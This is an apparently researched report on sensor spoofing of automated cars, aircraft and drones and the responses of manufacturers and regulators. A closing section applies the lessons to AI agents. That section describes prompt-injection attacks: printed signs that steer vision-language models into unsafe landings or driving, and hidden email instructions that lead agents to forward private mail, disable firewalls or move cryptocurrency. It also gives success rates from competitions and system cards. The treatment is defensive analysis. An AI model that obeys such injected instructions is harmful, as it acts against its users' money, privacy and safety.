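No lidar maker appears to have responded publicly to the nine-lidar study of 2024 or the 60 km/h test of 2025. Before publishing the 2025 test, Sato and colleagues warned well-known developers of Level 4 vehicles and of Level 3 cars, which drive themselves in limited conditions but can ask a person to take over. They do not report how the companies responded.

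Older lidars already had randomised pulse timing and fingerprinting, so these features were not a response to either study. The researchers have given two accounts of their purpose. In the university's news release, Bell quotes Sato as saying that newer lidars use them "to combat this line of attack". The 2025 paper states that manufacturers originally introduced them to prevent interference between lidars, "not for security purposes".

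The paper's account is more likely to be right, because it is explicit on the point, while the news release was a short explanation for the public. An engineer trying to ignore a neighbouring car's lidar would also probably use simple fingerprinting, since that lidar isn't designed to imitate the code.

Sato and colleagues urged lidar makers to strengthen fingerprinting and vary pulse timing as much as possible so that both features would work as security measures. Stronger fingerprinting takes more laser light, which reduces range and eye safety. Varying pulse timing more takes no extra light, so it should be the easier improvement. Manufacturers do not publish enough detail for a buyer to tell whether any of them has made this change.

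The clearest sign of industry engagement was Sony's work with some of the same researchers on the 2026 method for recovering erased objects. Sony has not announced a product that uses this research.

The Idaho National Laboratory, part of the US Department of Energy, is also looking for cybersecurity risks in Chinese-made lidars, though its review may have little to do with spoofing. One or more companies in the electric and autonomous vehicle industry are paying for the work. Gil (2026), in *U.S. Government Lab Reportedly Probing Chinese Lidar Security Risks*, relayed these details from a TechCrunch report based on two unnamed sources.

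*Урядова лабораторія США перевіряє китайські лідари на наявність вразливостей безпеки* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of the same report, adds that the lidar makers Hesai and RoboSense did not answer repeated requests for comment. The laboratory declined to discuss the project. One senator behind a bill to restrict these lidars said her main concern was spying. Even if the laboratory tests resistance to false pulses, the public may never see the results.

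### Waymo

Waymo did not immediately comment when a man in Arizona stopped its cars with a stop sign on his T-shirt, and it appears not to have answered publicly since. It also appears not to have published any results from its own tests of spoofed sensors. Waymo did not respond when Hong sought comment for an article on robotaxi cybersecurity in August 2026. As the lidar researchers acknowledged, its cars may well have defences that outsiders don't know about. Its lidars are not on the open market, so outside teams can't simply buy one and test it.

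Waymo's handling of an ordinary driving error left a much better public record. After a media report that one of its cars had failed to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, NHTSA (2025) opened an investigation. In December 2025 it formally asked Waymo for information about this and similar incidents. Waymo issued a recall late that year and updated its software, according to BGR's *Waymo Self-Driving Taxi Blocks A Bike Lane*. Outsiders can therefore learn what went wrong and what kind of remedy the company chose, even if they can't inspect the code.

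Waymo also reacted quickly to a prank that it could easily observe. Hong reported that about 50 people in San Francisco ordered its cars to the same dead-end street at once, and that Waymo disabled rides until the next morning because the cars had crowded the street. The prank involved no spoofing, because the orders were real and the sensors worked normally.

### The replies compared

The table includes the school-bus error for comparison, although nobody deceived the car.

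| Finding | Reply | Known change | Independent confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to Tesla's Autopilot computer, 2019 | Already fixed; no customer ever affected | Security updates in 2017 and 2018 | Partial: the researchers also reported a fix for their earlier attack |
| Stickers that formed a false lane line, 2019 | Tesla: no real-world concern, because the driver can override | None announced | None |
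| Phantoms shown to a Tesla, 2019–2020 | No comment on a modified car | Experimental stop-sign code removed, according to the researchers | None that later cars resist phantoms |
| Phantoms shown to a Mobileye device, 2019–2020 | No vulnerability or flaw | None announced | None |
| Speed sign altered with tape, 2020 | Mobileye: people can be fooled too, and the system assists a driver | Newer camera available; link to the finding unclear | Very limited test by McAfee |
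| False and erased objects in lidar, 2024–2025 | No public reply known | None known; existing protections were older | Researchers measured the older protections |
| Stop-sign T-shirt and Waymo, 2024 | No immediate comment | None announced | None |
| Waymo and a stopped school bus, 2025 | Recall | Software update | Public investigation and recall; effect of the update not established here |

A company marked "None announced" may still have responded. Tesla has rewritten much of its software since 2019, and new training data could have made it more resistant to false lane lines without anyone calling this a fix. Manufacturers also have a legitimate reason to keep some defences secret, since a detailed description could help an attacker. But customers then cannot tell a company with a good defence from one with none.

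Both studies of sign attacks on recent commercial cars left the car models unnamed. This caution protects drivers and manufacturers from copycats, but it also means that no company has to explain its result in public.

### How strong the manufacturers' case is

Manufacturers can point out that there are no known victims. Tesla said in 2019 that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by any of the research in Keen Lab's report, and the phantom researchers knew of no attacks outside their own tests. Published attacks also transfer poorly to commercial cars, so a company that rushed to counter every new one would spend much of its time on attacks that do not affect its products.

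Defences can also cause harm by rejecting real objects. Suppose that one sign in ten million is a deliberate fake, and that a filter catches every fake but wrongly rejects one real sign in 100,000. It would reject about 100 real signs for each fake it caught. If some of those were stop signs, the filter could easily cause more crashes than it prevented. This is a good reason to avoid crude filters, but it applies much less to checks that rarely affect normal driving, such as rejecting an 85 mph speed limit on a road mapped at 35 mph.

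The claim about victims is the hardest to assess, because a successful attack can look like an ordinary mistake. A driver whose car brakes for a projected figure may report only that it braked for nothing, and by then the projector may be gone. Tesla's reply did not explain how it had looked for affected customers. Tesla might detect a break-in from unusual commands or altered software in its data, but the same data would record a false lane line as a real one.

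Suppose that 20 spoofing attacks had taken place, and that each had a 5% chance of being recognised as an attack. The probability that nobody recognised any of them would be

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

The 5% is invented, but the calculation shows why several attacks could have happened even though none are known. The lack of known attacks is better evidence against serious harm, because investigators look closely at fatal crashes and are more likely to obtain the vehicle's data. Frequent, damaging attacks would probably have come to light by now, but attacks that caused only occasional unexplained stops might not have.

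Ordinary mistakes can closely resemble attacks. John McDermid, a professor who advises the British government on autonomous vehicles, described a driverless vehicle that braked hard because it mistook a life-size film advertisement on a bus for real pedestrians. Guessing Headlights' *Waymo Panic-Stopped at a Bus Ad* names Waymo in its headline but refers only to "a driverless vehicle" when describing the incident, so the operator is uncertain. The advertisement was not meant to deceive the vehicle, but a passenger would have experienced the same sudden stop if it had been, and only the operator would have had the sensor data needed to investigate.

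## How regulators responded

Companies could dismiss many of these findings because few rules required them to act on them. Binding rules for cars mostly address unauthorized access, and no regulator appears to require tests of a car's camera or lidar against deliberate deception. Aviation and shipping regulators have condemned interference with satellite signals and advised crews on how to cope with it. Most aircraft equipment that would resist false signals is due in 2029 or later.

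### What UN Regulation 155 requires

UN Regulation 155 is the main international rule on vehicle cybersecurity. In countries that apply it, manufacturers need cybersecurity approval for each new vehicle type. According to *UN R155 compliance*, a guide from the security company VicOne, the regulation has applied to all new vehicles in the European Union since July 2024 and to new vehicle types in Great Britain since 1 June 2026.

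*UN Regulation No. 155* (2025), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe, requires a manufacturer to first obtain a certificate for its cybersecurity management system. This system consists of the processes the manufacturer uses to identify risks, test protections, monitor for attacks and respond to them "within a reasonable timeframe". The processes must cover a model until the last vehicle is off the road. The certificate lasts up to three years.

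For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then assess the risks, protect against those it identifies and test the protections. The vehicle must also record data that would help investigators analyse an attack. At least once a year, the manufacturer must report the results of its monitoring, including new attacks, to the approval authority. The authority can withdraw the certificate if the report or the response is inadequate.

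The authority also tests a vehicle, alone or with the manufacturer, to check the protections that the manufacturer has documented. It concentrates on risks rated high in the risk assessment. The manufacturer writes that assessment, so if it rates false road signs as a low risk, the authority may never test the vehicle against them.

An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider. Three entries come close to spoofing, but the protections listed for them often don't fit:

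| Threat in the annex | Listed protection | Value against spoofing |
|---|---|---|
| False messages, including satellite navigation messages | Verify that messages are authentic and unaltered | Good where the signal carries proof of origin, which basic civilian GPS does not |
| Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access | Poor, because light reaches a camera or lidar without any such access |
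| Manipulation of the information a sensor collects | Measures against unauthorised access, listed for hardware tampering in general | Poor, because a false object on the road requires no access to the car |

The annex does not mention road signs, lane markings, projected images or lidar. It does include one suitable defence, comparing data from different sources, but only as something that "could" help, in a passage about threats such as falsified mileage.

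The list is a minimum, however. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk" and must find another protection if the listed one is insufficient. The regulation could therefore cover an altered sign if the manufacturer or the authority considered that risk relevant. A manufacturer might argue that the regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components", and that a sticker on the road does not threaten any component.

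Regulators have revised the entry on false messages. In 2022 the engineering body SAE International proposed clarifying how the regulation treats authentication of satellite messages, according to GlobalAutoRegs, which tracks vehicle rules. In 2023 the parties voted 35 to 0 for an amendment that improved the explanations and examples of spoofing. A similar amendment could address cameras and lidar without a new regulation.

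### A deceptive sign between two standards

Regulation 155 leaves the engineering methods to the manufacturer. A footnote gives three standards as examples of what an assessor should know. The difference between them is easiest to see with a car that drives past a stop sign:

- If a failed chip corrupted the camera image, the hazard comes under ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions.
- If snow partly covered the sign and a working detector missed it, the hazard comes under ISO 21448. This standard covers systems that do what their engineers built them to do but are not good enough for the situation.
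- If an intruder changed the software so that it ignored stop signs, the hazard comes under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for security engineering.

If somebody alters the sign on purpose, nothing in the car has failed and nobody has broken into it, so the technical problem is the kind that ISO 21448 addresses. But the cause is deliberate, and ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope.

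ISO/SAE 21434 can cover tape stuck on a road sign if engineers treat it as an attack on the integrity of the car's perception. They would then rate the possible harm and the feasibility of the attack. One method in the standard bases feasibility on the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment an attacker needs, so the tape would probably rate as highly feasible. However, the analysis starts from what needs protection in the vehicle's electronics, so a security team may never consider a roadside sign.

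The choice of standard affects how engineers treat rare events. A safety engineer can reasonably accept a misreading that happens once in a hundred million signs, but an attacker who finds the combination of marks that causes it can make it happen whenever a car passes. The methods in ISO 21448 are still useful because they involve searching for conditions that trigger errors. Safety and security teams should both analyse such cases, but neither standard clearly assigns them, so they can easily go unanalysed.

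### Guidance and recalls in the United States

The United States does not apply UN Regulation 155. American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, none of which is a general cybersecurity standard. NHTSA's 2022 guidance covers spoofing better than the binding UN annex, since it lists modified road signs and spoofed lidar, but it is voluntary.

Regulators' legal force comes from recall law, which requires manufacturers to recall vehicles with a defect that creates an unreasonable safety risk, whether or not an attacker is involved. In 2015 Fiat Chrysler recalled about 1.4 million vehicles after two researchers took remote control of a Jeep, although no criminal was known to have done so. No American recall appears to have followed a demonstration that only deceived a car's sensors.

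Waymo's June 2026 recall shows how the regulatory system handles a car that misreads the road without anyone deceiving it. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reported that Waymo's cars had driven past ramp-closure signs on motorways in California and Arizona and into construction zones. Waymo's safety committee examined six such incidents in late April and learned of seven more in May, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*.

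Waymo restricted motorway driving while its engineers looked for the cause. NHTSA's recall notice (2026) covers 3,871 automated driving systems and warns that a car might enter a closed zone "and continue driving at speed". *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), a copy of the agency's recall data, dates the software update from 16 June, four days after Waymo's report.

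Quartz (2026) reported that, according to NHTSA, the software in the 13 incidents may have failed to detect the closure signs or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. The second is a planning error, so perception may explain only some of the incidents. Either way, the agency did not need to identify an attacker, or even a crash, for the fault to count as a defect.

An altered sign would be a harder case for regulators, because the manufacturer could argue that the person who altered it created the risk. That argument would be weak if the alteration was so small that any driver would still have read the sign correctly. In the Waymo case, the closure signs were genuine, so the fault was plainly in the car. That case also began with repeated incidents on public roads, whereas a researcher on a closed track can usually offer only a demonstration.

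Incident reporting has a similar limit. A standing order from NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or Level 2 driver assistance, so a company does not have to report a robotaxi that stops for a false sign and then drives on without crashing.

### China and Britain

China has a mandatory standard, GB 44495-2024, which has applied to new vehicle types since January 2026 and will extend to existing types in 2028. Like the UN regulation, it requires a cybersecurity management system. It also sets technical requirements and test methods for external connections, communications, software updates and data, so less depends on the manufacturer's view of what needs testing. This makes it stricter than the UN regulation about intrusion into a vehicle's systems, but a car could probably pass without its camera being tested with a false sign.

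In Britain, Regulation 155 now covers the cybersecurity of new vehicle types, and the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a separate system for authorising self-driving vehicles. The government plans to bring that system fully into force in 2027. The Act calls for safety principles that make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and it provides for official inspectors to investigate incidents.

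Comparing a car with a competent driver could help regulators address spoofing. A car that accelerated to 85 mph because of tape on a 35 mph sign would fall short of that standard, whether or not its makers considered the tape a cyberattack. How much spoofing the standard covers will depend on the detailed principles and on how regulators test against them.

### Condemnation and reports in aviation and shipping

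The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for aviation, was slow to take spoofing seriously. A 2003 ICAO conference recommended ways to reduce radio frequency interference (RFI), but none specific to spoofing. According to ICAO's *Global Updates on GNSS RFI Matters* (2026), participants thought spoofing was difficult to carry out and expected normal procedures to detect it.

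By October 2025 ICAO's member states had taken a much stronger position. ICAO announced that its Assembly had condemned Russia and North Korea for interfering with satellite navigation and endorsed a finding that both had breached the 1944 convention on civil aviation. The Star's *UN aviation assembly closes with rebuke of Russia over satellite navigation jamming* (2025) reported that Russia, which denies the charge, also failed to win back its seat on ICAO's governing council. ICAO cannot switch off a transmitter or fine a government, and the interference continued. In September 2026 ICAO still listed satellite interference among the military technologies that endanger civil aircraft, according to ATC News' *ICAO statement on the safety and security of international civil aviation* (2026).

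The main international measure for shipping is a joint statement from March 2025 by ICAO, the International Maritime Organization (IMO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio use. It asks governments to protect satellite signals, make the systems that rely on them more resilient, keep enough conventional navigation aids, improve cooperation between civil and military authorities, and report interference (Alnadaf, 2026, *Global Developments related to GNSS RFI*). The IMO's safety committee had already recognised interference as a substantial risk to navigation. The IMO's main safety treaty requires ships to carry a suitable position receiver but doesn't require that receiver to be tested against false signals.

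Incident reporting is very uneven. In May 2025 ICAO's Asia-Pacific office told a meeting that it had received "not a single incident report" since the previous year, although it had sent governments a form. It then approached the affected states directly. By February 2026 only Thailand had supplied compiled data. India had sent completed forms, but the office could not extract information from hundreds of them and was waiting for a summary.

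EU law imposes a stronger reporting duty, requiring crews and airlines to report events that could endanger an aircraft, usually within 72 hours. Reported interference events in Europe rose from 3,200 in 2022 to 12,000 in 2024, according to a paper submitted to ICAO's 2025 Assembly. Europe also has more interference than many regions, so the duty explains only part of why it has more reports.

In the United States, the FAA learns of most spoofing cases from reports. *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns*, published in November 2026 by GAO, the congressional auditor, found that the FAA lacked tools to detect spoofing as it happens. Officials blamed the gap on budgets. GAO made nine recommendations, beginning with a full assessment of the threats.

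GAO attributes the 2022 GPS disruption around Dallas, which delayed more than 230 departures, to a spoofing attack. The FAA said at the time that it had seen no evidence of deliberate interference. With continuous monitoring, the FAA might have established what had happened.

### Advice now, equipment later

Pilots have received most of the practical help so far. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the fourth revision of its safety bulletin on interference on 3 July 2026. The revision added standard phrases for pilots and controllers, new training recommendations, and advice on electronic flight bags, the tablets that hold a crew's charts and documents (EASA, 2026).

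EASA's bulletin *SIB 2022-02R4* states that its recommendations "are not mandatory". It also notes that no cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing, so the procedures are weakest against a false position that looks normal. The FAA's guidance to pilots on interference is also advisory.

EASA can order changes to aircraft through an airworthiness directive if it finds an unsafe condition in their design. It did not consider GNSS interference a formal "unsafe condition" in one edition of its bulletin, according to AIN's *EASA Updates GNSS Interference Advice*. This has some logic, because the receivers work as certified and the cause is outside the aircraft, but it leaves airlines flying with receivers that cannot recognise a forged signal.

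Thirteen EU governments asked the European Commission for immediate action in June 2025. This led to the *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026), by EASA and EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic. The plan includes shared monitoring and measures for the short, medium and longer term. EASA quoted its director, Florian Guillermet, as saying that actions such as raising pilot awareness had contained the threat so far, but that "more needs to be done".

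ICAO is also standardising its warnings to pilots about interference. These notices have used 18 different codes, which makes them hard to filter. The recommended wording will distinguish jamming, where satellite navigation "may be unreliable", from spoofing, where it "may be misleading". According to Alnadaf's timetable, an update in 2029 will introduce a separate code for spoofing.

New equipment will take longer. ICAO's *Global Navigation Satellite Systems (GNSS) Radio Frequency Interference (RFI)*, a paper from July 2025, and Alnadaf's later roadmap give these dates:

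| Measure | Expected date |
|---|---|
| Interference detection on board | 2027–2029 |
| International standards for Galileo message authentication in aircraft | 2029 |
| Design principles to stop one corrupted navigation system from affecting others | 2030 |
| First aircraft use of receivers with two frequencies and several satellite systems | 2032–2035 |

Galileo's message authentication has been available to other users since 2025, so aviation will be at least four years behind. The 2029 standards will describe how the feature should work in aircraft but won't require airlines to install it. Certification is slow for good reason, since a receiver that wrongly rejects genuine signals could also endanger a flight. But an airliner can stay in service for more than 20 years, so without a requirement to refit older aircraft, many will probably still have vulnerable receivers in the 2040s.

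### The exception for national security

In 2023 a world radio conference adopted a resolution on protecting satellite navigation. Critics said it allowed governments to jam and spoof signals. RNT Foundation's *ITU*, a commentary on the resolution, relays the view that the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) had "normalized" both practices.

ITU's *Resolution 676 (WRC-23)* (2023) urges governments to act against unauthorised transmitters and to report interference when they consider it appropriate. It also urges them to encourage cooperation between radio regulators and aviation, maritime and security authorities, "without prejudice to the right of administrations to deny access" to satellite navigation for security or defence purposes.

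"Without prejudice" normally means that a text leaves an existing right unchanged. The resolution therefore grants no new permission, but it implies that governments already have a right to deny access. It does not say where that right comes from, whether it stops at a country's borders, or whether the government must warn anyone. It also mentions only denying access, which describes jamming much better than spoofing.

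Aviation specialists disagree about how much the clause changed. In *Resolution COM5/5 (WRC-23)*, a paper for ICAO's radio spectrum panel, Mettrop (2024) argued that it recognised this right globally for the first time. He feared that it would strengthen the military's position against civil regulators, including in Britain, where the two have a written agreement on jamming trials. In the slides *Resolution 676 (WRC-23)*, Kolb (2026), a Boeing spectrum specialist, quotes an ICAO panel, which reported that the clause only restates a right dating from the 1950s and that governments would not have accepted the resolution without the clause.

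The older ITU constitution partly supports Kolb's account. It leaves countries free to run military radio installations but requires those installations to avoid harmful interference as far as possible. Mettrop's concern is still reasonable, since a government can now quote a recent text specifically about satellite navigation.

The ITU's Radio Regulations Board has since interpreted the clause narrowly. The ITU's *Harmful Interference to Radio Navigation Satellite Service*, a record of the Board's decisions, says governments should read the clause together with the rules against harmful interference. One of those rules prohibits all stations from transmitting "false or misleading signals". The Board found that the jamming and spoofing reported to it directly violated this rule, and that a war between two countries did not excuse endangering others.

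The clause is therefore a poor defence for spoofing that reaches a neighbour's aircraft. But the Board can only urge governments to comply. It said in 2025 that Russia was deliberately causing interference to protect its infrastructure, and in 2026 it recorded that Russia had not answered Latvia's reports.

The Board had more success with Israel. After complaints from Jordan and Egypt, Israel promised to transmit only against an imminent and verifiable threat, for no more than 15 minutes at a time. By late 2025 nobody had reported further interference, and the Board considered the cases resolved. This was before the 2026 war with Iran, so it is weak evidence of how such a promise holds up in a major conflict, but it does show that a country can limit interference without giving up the option of using it.

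### Drone rules

In 2012 Humphreys and his colleagues recommended that the United States require spoof-resistant navigation on heavier non-recreational drones. The FAA's main rule for small commercial drones, Part 107, contains no such requirement. It limits how and where people may fly, but does not require airworthiness certification, which could include a navigation test. Another FAA rule requires most of these drones to broadcast their identity and position, so a drone that accepts a false satellite signal may also broadcast a false position to the authorities.

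The EU's technical rules for mass-market drones require several classes to protect the control link against unauthorised access, but they do not require a test with false satellite signals. For riskier flights, operators must assess the risks and show that the outside services they depend on are adequate. An authority could reasonably apply this to satellite navigation and ask what the drone does when its position is wrong, though the answer would vary by operator and authority.

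None of these civil rules applies to the Ukrainian military drones that strayed into the Baltic states.

### Tests, reports and equipment compared

| Measure | Test under deception | Incident reports | Equipment changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Only if the risk assessment leads to one | Required yearly, to the authority | Required for risks the manufacturer identifies |
| China's GB 44495-2024 | Set tests, apparently none with false signs or lidar returns | Manufacturer needs a process for reporting vulnerabilities | Required, mainly against break-ins |
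| NHTSA guidance | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| US recalls and crash reporting | None | Required for safety defects and certain crashes | Required if there is a safety defect |
| ICAO resolutions and roadmap | None | Urged | Standards planned, installation not yet required |
| IMO, in the joint statement | None | Urged | Governments urged to keep conventional aids |
| EASA bulletin | None | Required by separate EU law | Recommended |
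| ITU resolution | None | Left to the affected country | None |
| FAA Part 107 for drones | None | Required for serious accidents | None against spoofing |
| EU rules for mass-market drones | None | Required for serious events | Protected control link on some classes |

The most obvious gap in regulation is testing. For satellite signals, tests are clearly practical, since Norway already lets companies try their equipment under false signals every year. Testing cars is harder because manufacturers would soon train their software to recognise a fixed set of false signs or images. An authority could avoid this by using a different, confidential set for each test. It would also have to test the car with genuine signs and obstacles, because a car could otherwise pass by ignoring anything unusual.

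## Which lessons carry over to AI agents

A regulator could test a car with unfamiliar false signs and check whether its software classifies them correctly. Some experimental vehicles also act on the words on a sign, which gives an attacker another way to influence them. Software agents that browse the web, read email and make payments have the same weakness, and they are already in wide use.

### Written signs that redirect a machine

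A vision-language model is a neural network that takes images and text as input and outputs text. Robotics researchers use these models to handle rare situations that engineers did not foresee. The model chooses an action in words, and a conventional controller carries it out.

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, tested whether a written sign in the camera's view could change that choice. This is a form of prompt injection, in which an AI agent wrongly treats text or images in what it reads as instructions. (An AI agent is a language-model system that reads material from its surroundings and takes actions.) They used four settings:

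- *Emergency landing:* a drone in a simulated city had to choose between two rooftops, only one of them safe.
- *Driving:* an experimental driving agent called DriveLM answered questions about street images and then chose an action, such as braking for people on a crossing.
- *Tracking:* a drone system called CloudTrack searched simulated scenes for a police car that its operator had described in words.
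- *Robotic car:* a real robotic car faced an obstacle and should have stopped.

The assumed attacker couldn't touch the machine, break into its software or inspect the model. But the attacker could query the same model in advance, and knew the task and the developer's standing instructions to the model. The researchers used software to search for signs that worked across many views of a scene, because a real attacker wouldn't know exactly which image the camera would record.

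The researchers tested the openly available model InternVL and OpenAI's GPT-4o. The table shows how often each model gave the answer the attacker wanted. For the first three settings, the researchers used images that they had not used to design the signs.

| Setting | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
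| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Tracking | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Robotic car, two versions | 4.3% | 87.8% and 92.5% | 17.4% | 54.3% and 42.1% |

The columns without a sign matter because InternVL often made the wrong choice even without one. In the driving test, the sign raised its error rate by only 18 percentage points, and the uncertainty on each figure was almost as large. The results for GPT-4o are much clearer. The paper's introduction gives a top rate of 95.5% for tracking, but the highest figure in its main results is 92.5%.

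For the robotic car, the researchers printed the signs and photographed the scene with the car's camera under different lighting. The success rates appear to count the model's commands for these photographs, not collisions. In one example, GPT-4o's written explanation identified the obstacle and the risk of hitting it, but cited the sign as a reason to go ahead.

The landing test also ran as a continuous simulation, in which the drone's view changed as it descended. The drone always landed on the safe roof without the sign, but it landed on the dangerous roof in 92% of runs when the sign was present.

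Some of the simpler signs failed, and signs designed for a single image didn't work well on other images. In the landing test, these single-image signs worked 84% of the time on the images they were made for but only 48% on new ones. Signs designed for many images worked about equally well on the original and new images.

There appears to be no public report of anyone steering a deployed vehicle in this way. Burbano and colleagues describe none, although they note that some commercial drone controllers can run models of this kind. The closest case on public roads is the Waymo cars that stopped for a T-shirt printed with a stop sign, but ordinary driving software already recognises stop signs, so the incident is not evidence that the cars were following written instructions. Both models in the study date from 2024, and newer ones may resist such signs better.

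### Prompt injection in agents that read and act

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise an inbox. The agent's software adds the emails after the user's request, so the model receives both as one sequence of text. One email contains a hidden instruction to forward private messages to a stranger. If the model treats that instruction as part of its task, it uses its email tool to send the messages.

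George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary between the data and the instructions". The attacker does not need access to the conversation between user and agent. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), it is enough to place content where the agent will read it, such as a web page, email, document or database record.

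Security specialists call this *indirect* prompt injection. In *direct* prompt injection, the user tries to override the developer's instructions. Indirect injection is more like spoofing because the user is usually the victim.

Anthropic explains that browsing makes the problem worse because any page, advertisement or embedded document could contain malicious instructions, and because an agent that controls a browser can click buttons, fill in forms and download files. If the agent can also make payments, a successful injection can cost the user money. *LivePI* (2026) tested such attacks, including attempts to make agents forward private email, switch off a firewall and transfer cryptocurrency. Attacks that arrived by email succeeded 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model.

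### Measurements from 2026

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition, organised with AI laboratories and government AI institutes, in which 464 participants made more than 271,000 attack attempts against 13 models. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and also met criteria for concealing it. About 3% of attempts succeeded, and every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% to 8.5%. The participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which a real attacker normally can't.

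The security company Gray Swan built a benchmark from the attacks in its competitions that transferred best between models, with the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart as partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published in September for Claude Fable 5.1, reports that attackers succeeded against that model 0.1% of the time with one attempt and 1.0% with up to 15. With 15 attempts, the attackers' success rate was 9.2% against the best model from another company and between 24% and 53% against most others.

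Such rankings need careful interpretation because companies test their models with different safeguards switched on. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also advises caution in comparing different companies' models on results from Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, because Gray Swan had trained Shade against Claude models.

Anthropic also published success rates for attackers that had many attempts at each scenario. Probes are detectors that inspect what a tool returns, such as a web page or a file, before the model acts on it. The added safeguards for browsing also included a filter that can block dangerous actions.

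| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Attempts that succeeded | With added safeguards | Scenarios breached at least once | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Controlling a computer's screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 2.64% | 0% | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 |

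The coding figures come from a stress test in which the attacker had trained on the same 40 scenarios and had 200 attempts at each. A criminal would normally know much less and risk detection with every failure. The browsing result is encouraging, but zero breaches in 110 scenarios is still consistent with a true breach rate of up to about 2.7% in similar scenarios, at 95% confidence.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, reports that resistance to indirect injection rose from 96.23% to 99.79% in the company's own tests. The failure rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, or to about one-eighteenth of what it was. OpenAI had retired two older tests because recent models passed them almost every time.

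These results are real progress. They also show why a single success rate means little without a description of the attacker, the number of attempts and the tools the agent could use.

### Receiving an input does not give it authority

The University of Texas team could take over a drone because civilian GPS signals carry no proof of who sent them, a gap that Galileo's authentication is meant to close. The lesson is that an input should not have authority merely because the system received it.

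An agent should not treat an email in the user's inbox as an instruction from the user. Developers can apply this rule inside the model or outside it. OpenAI trains its models to give the developer's and user's instructions priority over anything in third-party content. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* recommends that, in addition, ordinary program code outside the model check every action against what the user has authorised. This check is more dependable for simple limits because the code doesn't process the text that could mislead the model.

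The comparison with satellite navigation is imperfect because a navigation signal is only data, while an agent often has to follow instructions it finds. If a user asks an agent to complete a tax form according to the official guidance, the agent would be useless if it ignored all instructions in the guidance. It has to distinguish instructions that help it do the task from ones that would change the task.

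Proof of origin also leaves two problems unsolved. A genuine message can still do harm, as when someone rebroadcasts a real Galileo signal late or a criminal writes from a supplier's hacked email account. And in public places there may be no list of trusted senders. Burbano and colleagues point out that authentication suits a smart speaker used by a known household but not a vehicle on a public street, where a stranger holding a sign at roadworks may have the right to direct traffic.

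### Two sources and a supplier's bank details

Automated cars compare sensors because any one of them can be wrong. This sensor fusion helped against false lidar points when the camera showed an empty road, but it helped much less when the false points lay in the same direction as a real car.

The following example for an AI agent is hypothetical. A company's agent receives an invoice with new bank details for a regular supplier. Before paying, it looks up the details in two other places. Suppose each source is false with probability 0.1. If the sources are independent, the probability that both are false is

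0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

Now suppose the two sources are web pages whose owners copied the details from the same directory. Both pages are false whenever the directory is, so the probability that both are false is still 0.1, and the second confirmation gives the agent no new information.

Most real sources fall somewhere in between. If *p* is the probability that each source is false, and *r* measures how strongly their errors go together, from 0 for no connection to 1 for perfect copies, then

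probability that both are false = *p*² + *r* × *p* × (1 − *p*)

With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.5, the result is 0.055, so a moderate connection between the sources removes half the benefit of checking the second one.

The 0.01 figure applies to errors that occur by chance. A fraudster who wants the payment has a reason to falsify both sources, and may find it easy if the supplier's website and email share a password. Calling a phone number on the invoice doesn't help, because whoever forged the bank details could have forged the number too. Calling a number from a contract signed years earlier is a much better check, because the fraudster would have had to plan that far ahead to falsify it.

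The same question applies to layers of defence. Anthropic's probes check what comes into the model and its action filter checks what goes out, so the company says an attack would have to defeat both independently. The system card doesn't report how often each layer fails by itself, but it allows a rough comparison between the probes and the models' own resistance.

Adding probes as a second layer of defense cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate by about 77% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 80% for Claude Opus 5, but by only 19% for Claude Sonnet 5 (all with extended reasoning). If the probes caught attacks independently of the model, these reductions should have been similar. Sonnet 5 resisted most attacks without probes, and the probes seem to have missed most of the attacks that succeeded against it.

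Using one AI model to check another may have the same flaw. In the public competition, attacks that worked on the most resistant models also worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time.

Cross-checking sources is harder for agents than for cars. A camera and a lidar work on different physical principles, and engineers know which sensor supplied which reading. Two web pages that look unrelated can have the same origin, and somebody who copies a false claim can reword it in seconds. An agent that counts confirmations without tracing where they came from may become more confident as a false claim spreads.

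### Test the agent with its tools

When Wang and colleagues tried published sign attacks on commercial cars, 28 of 30 combinations failed, although the attacks had often worked on models tested alone. Evidence from agents supports testing the complete system just as strongly, but the system around an agent's model can also make an attack easier.

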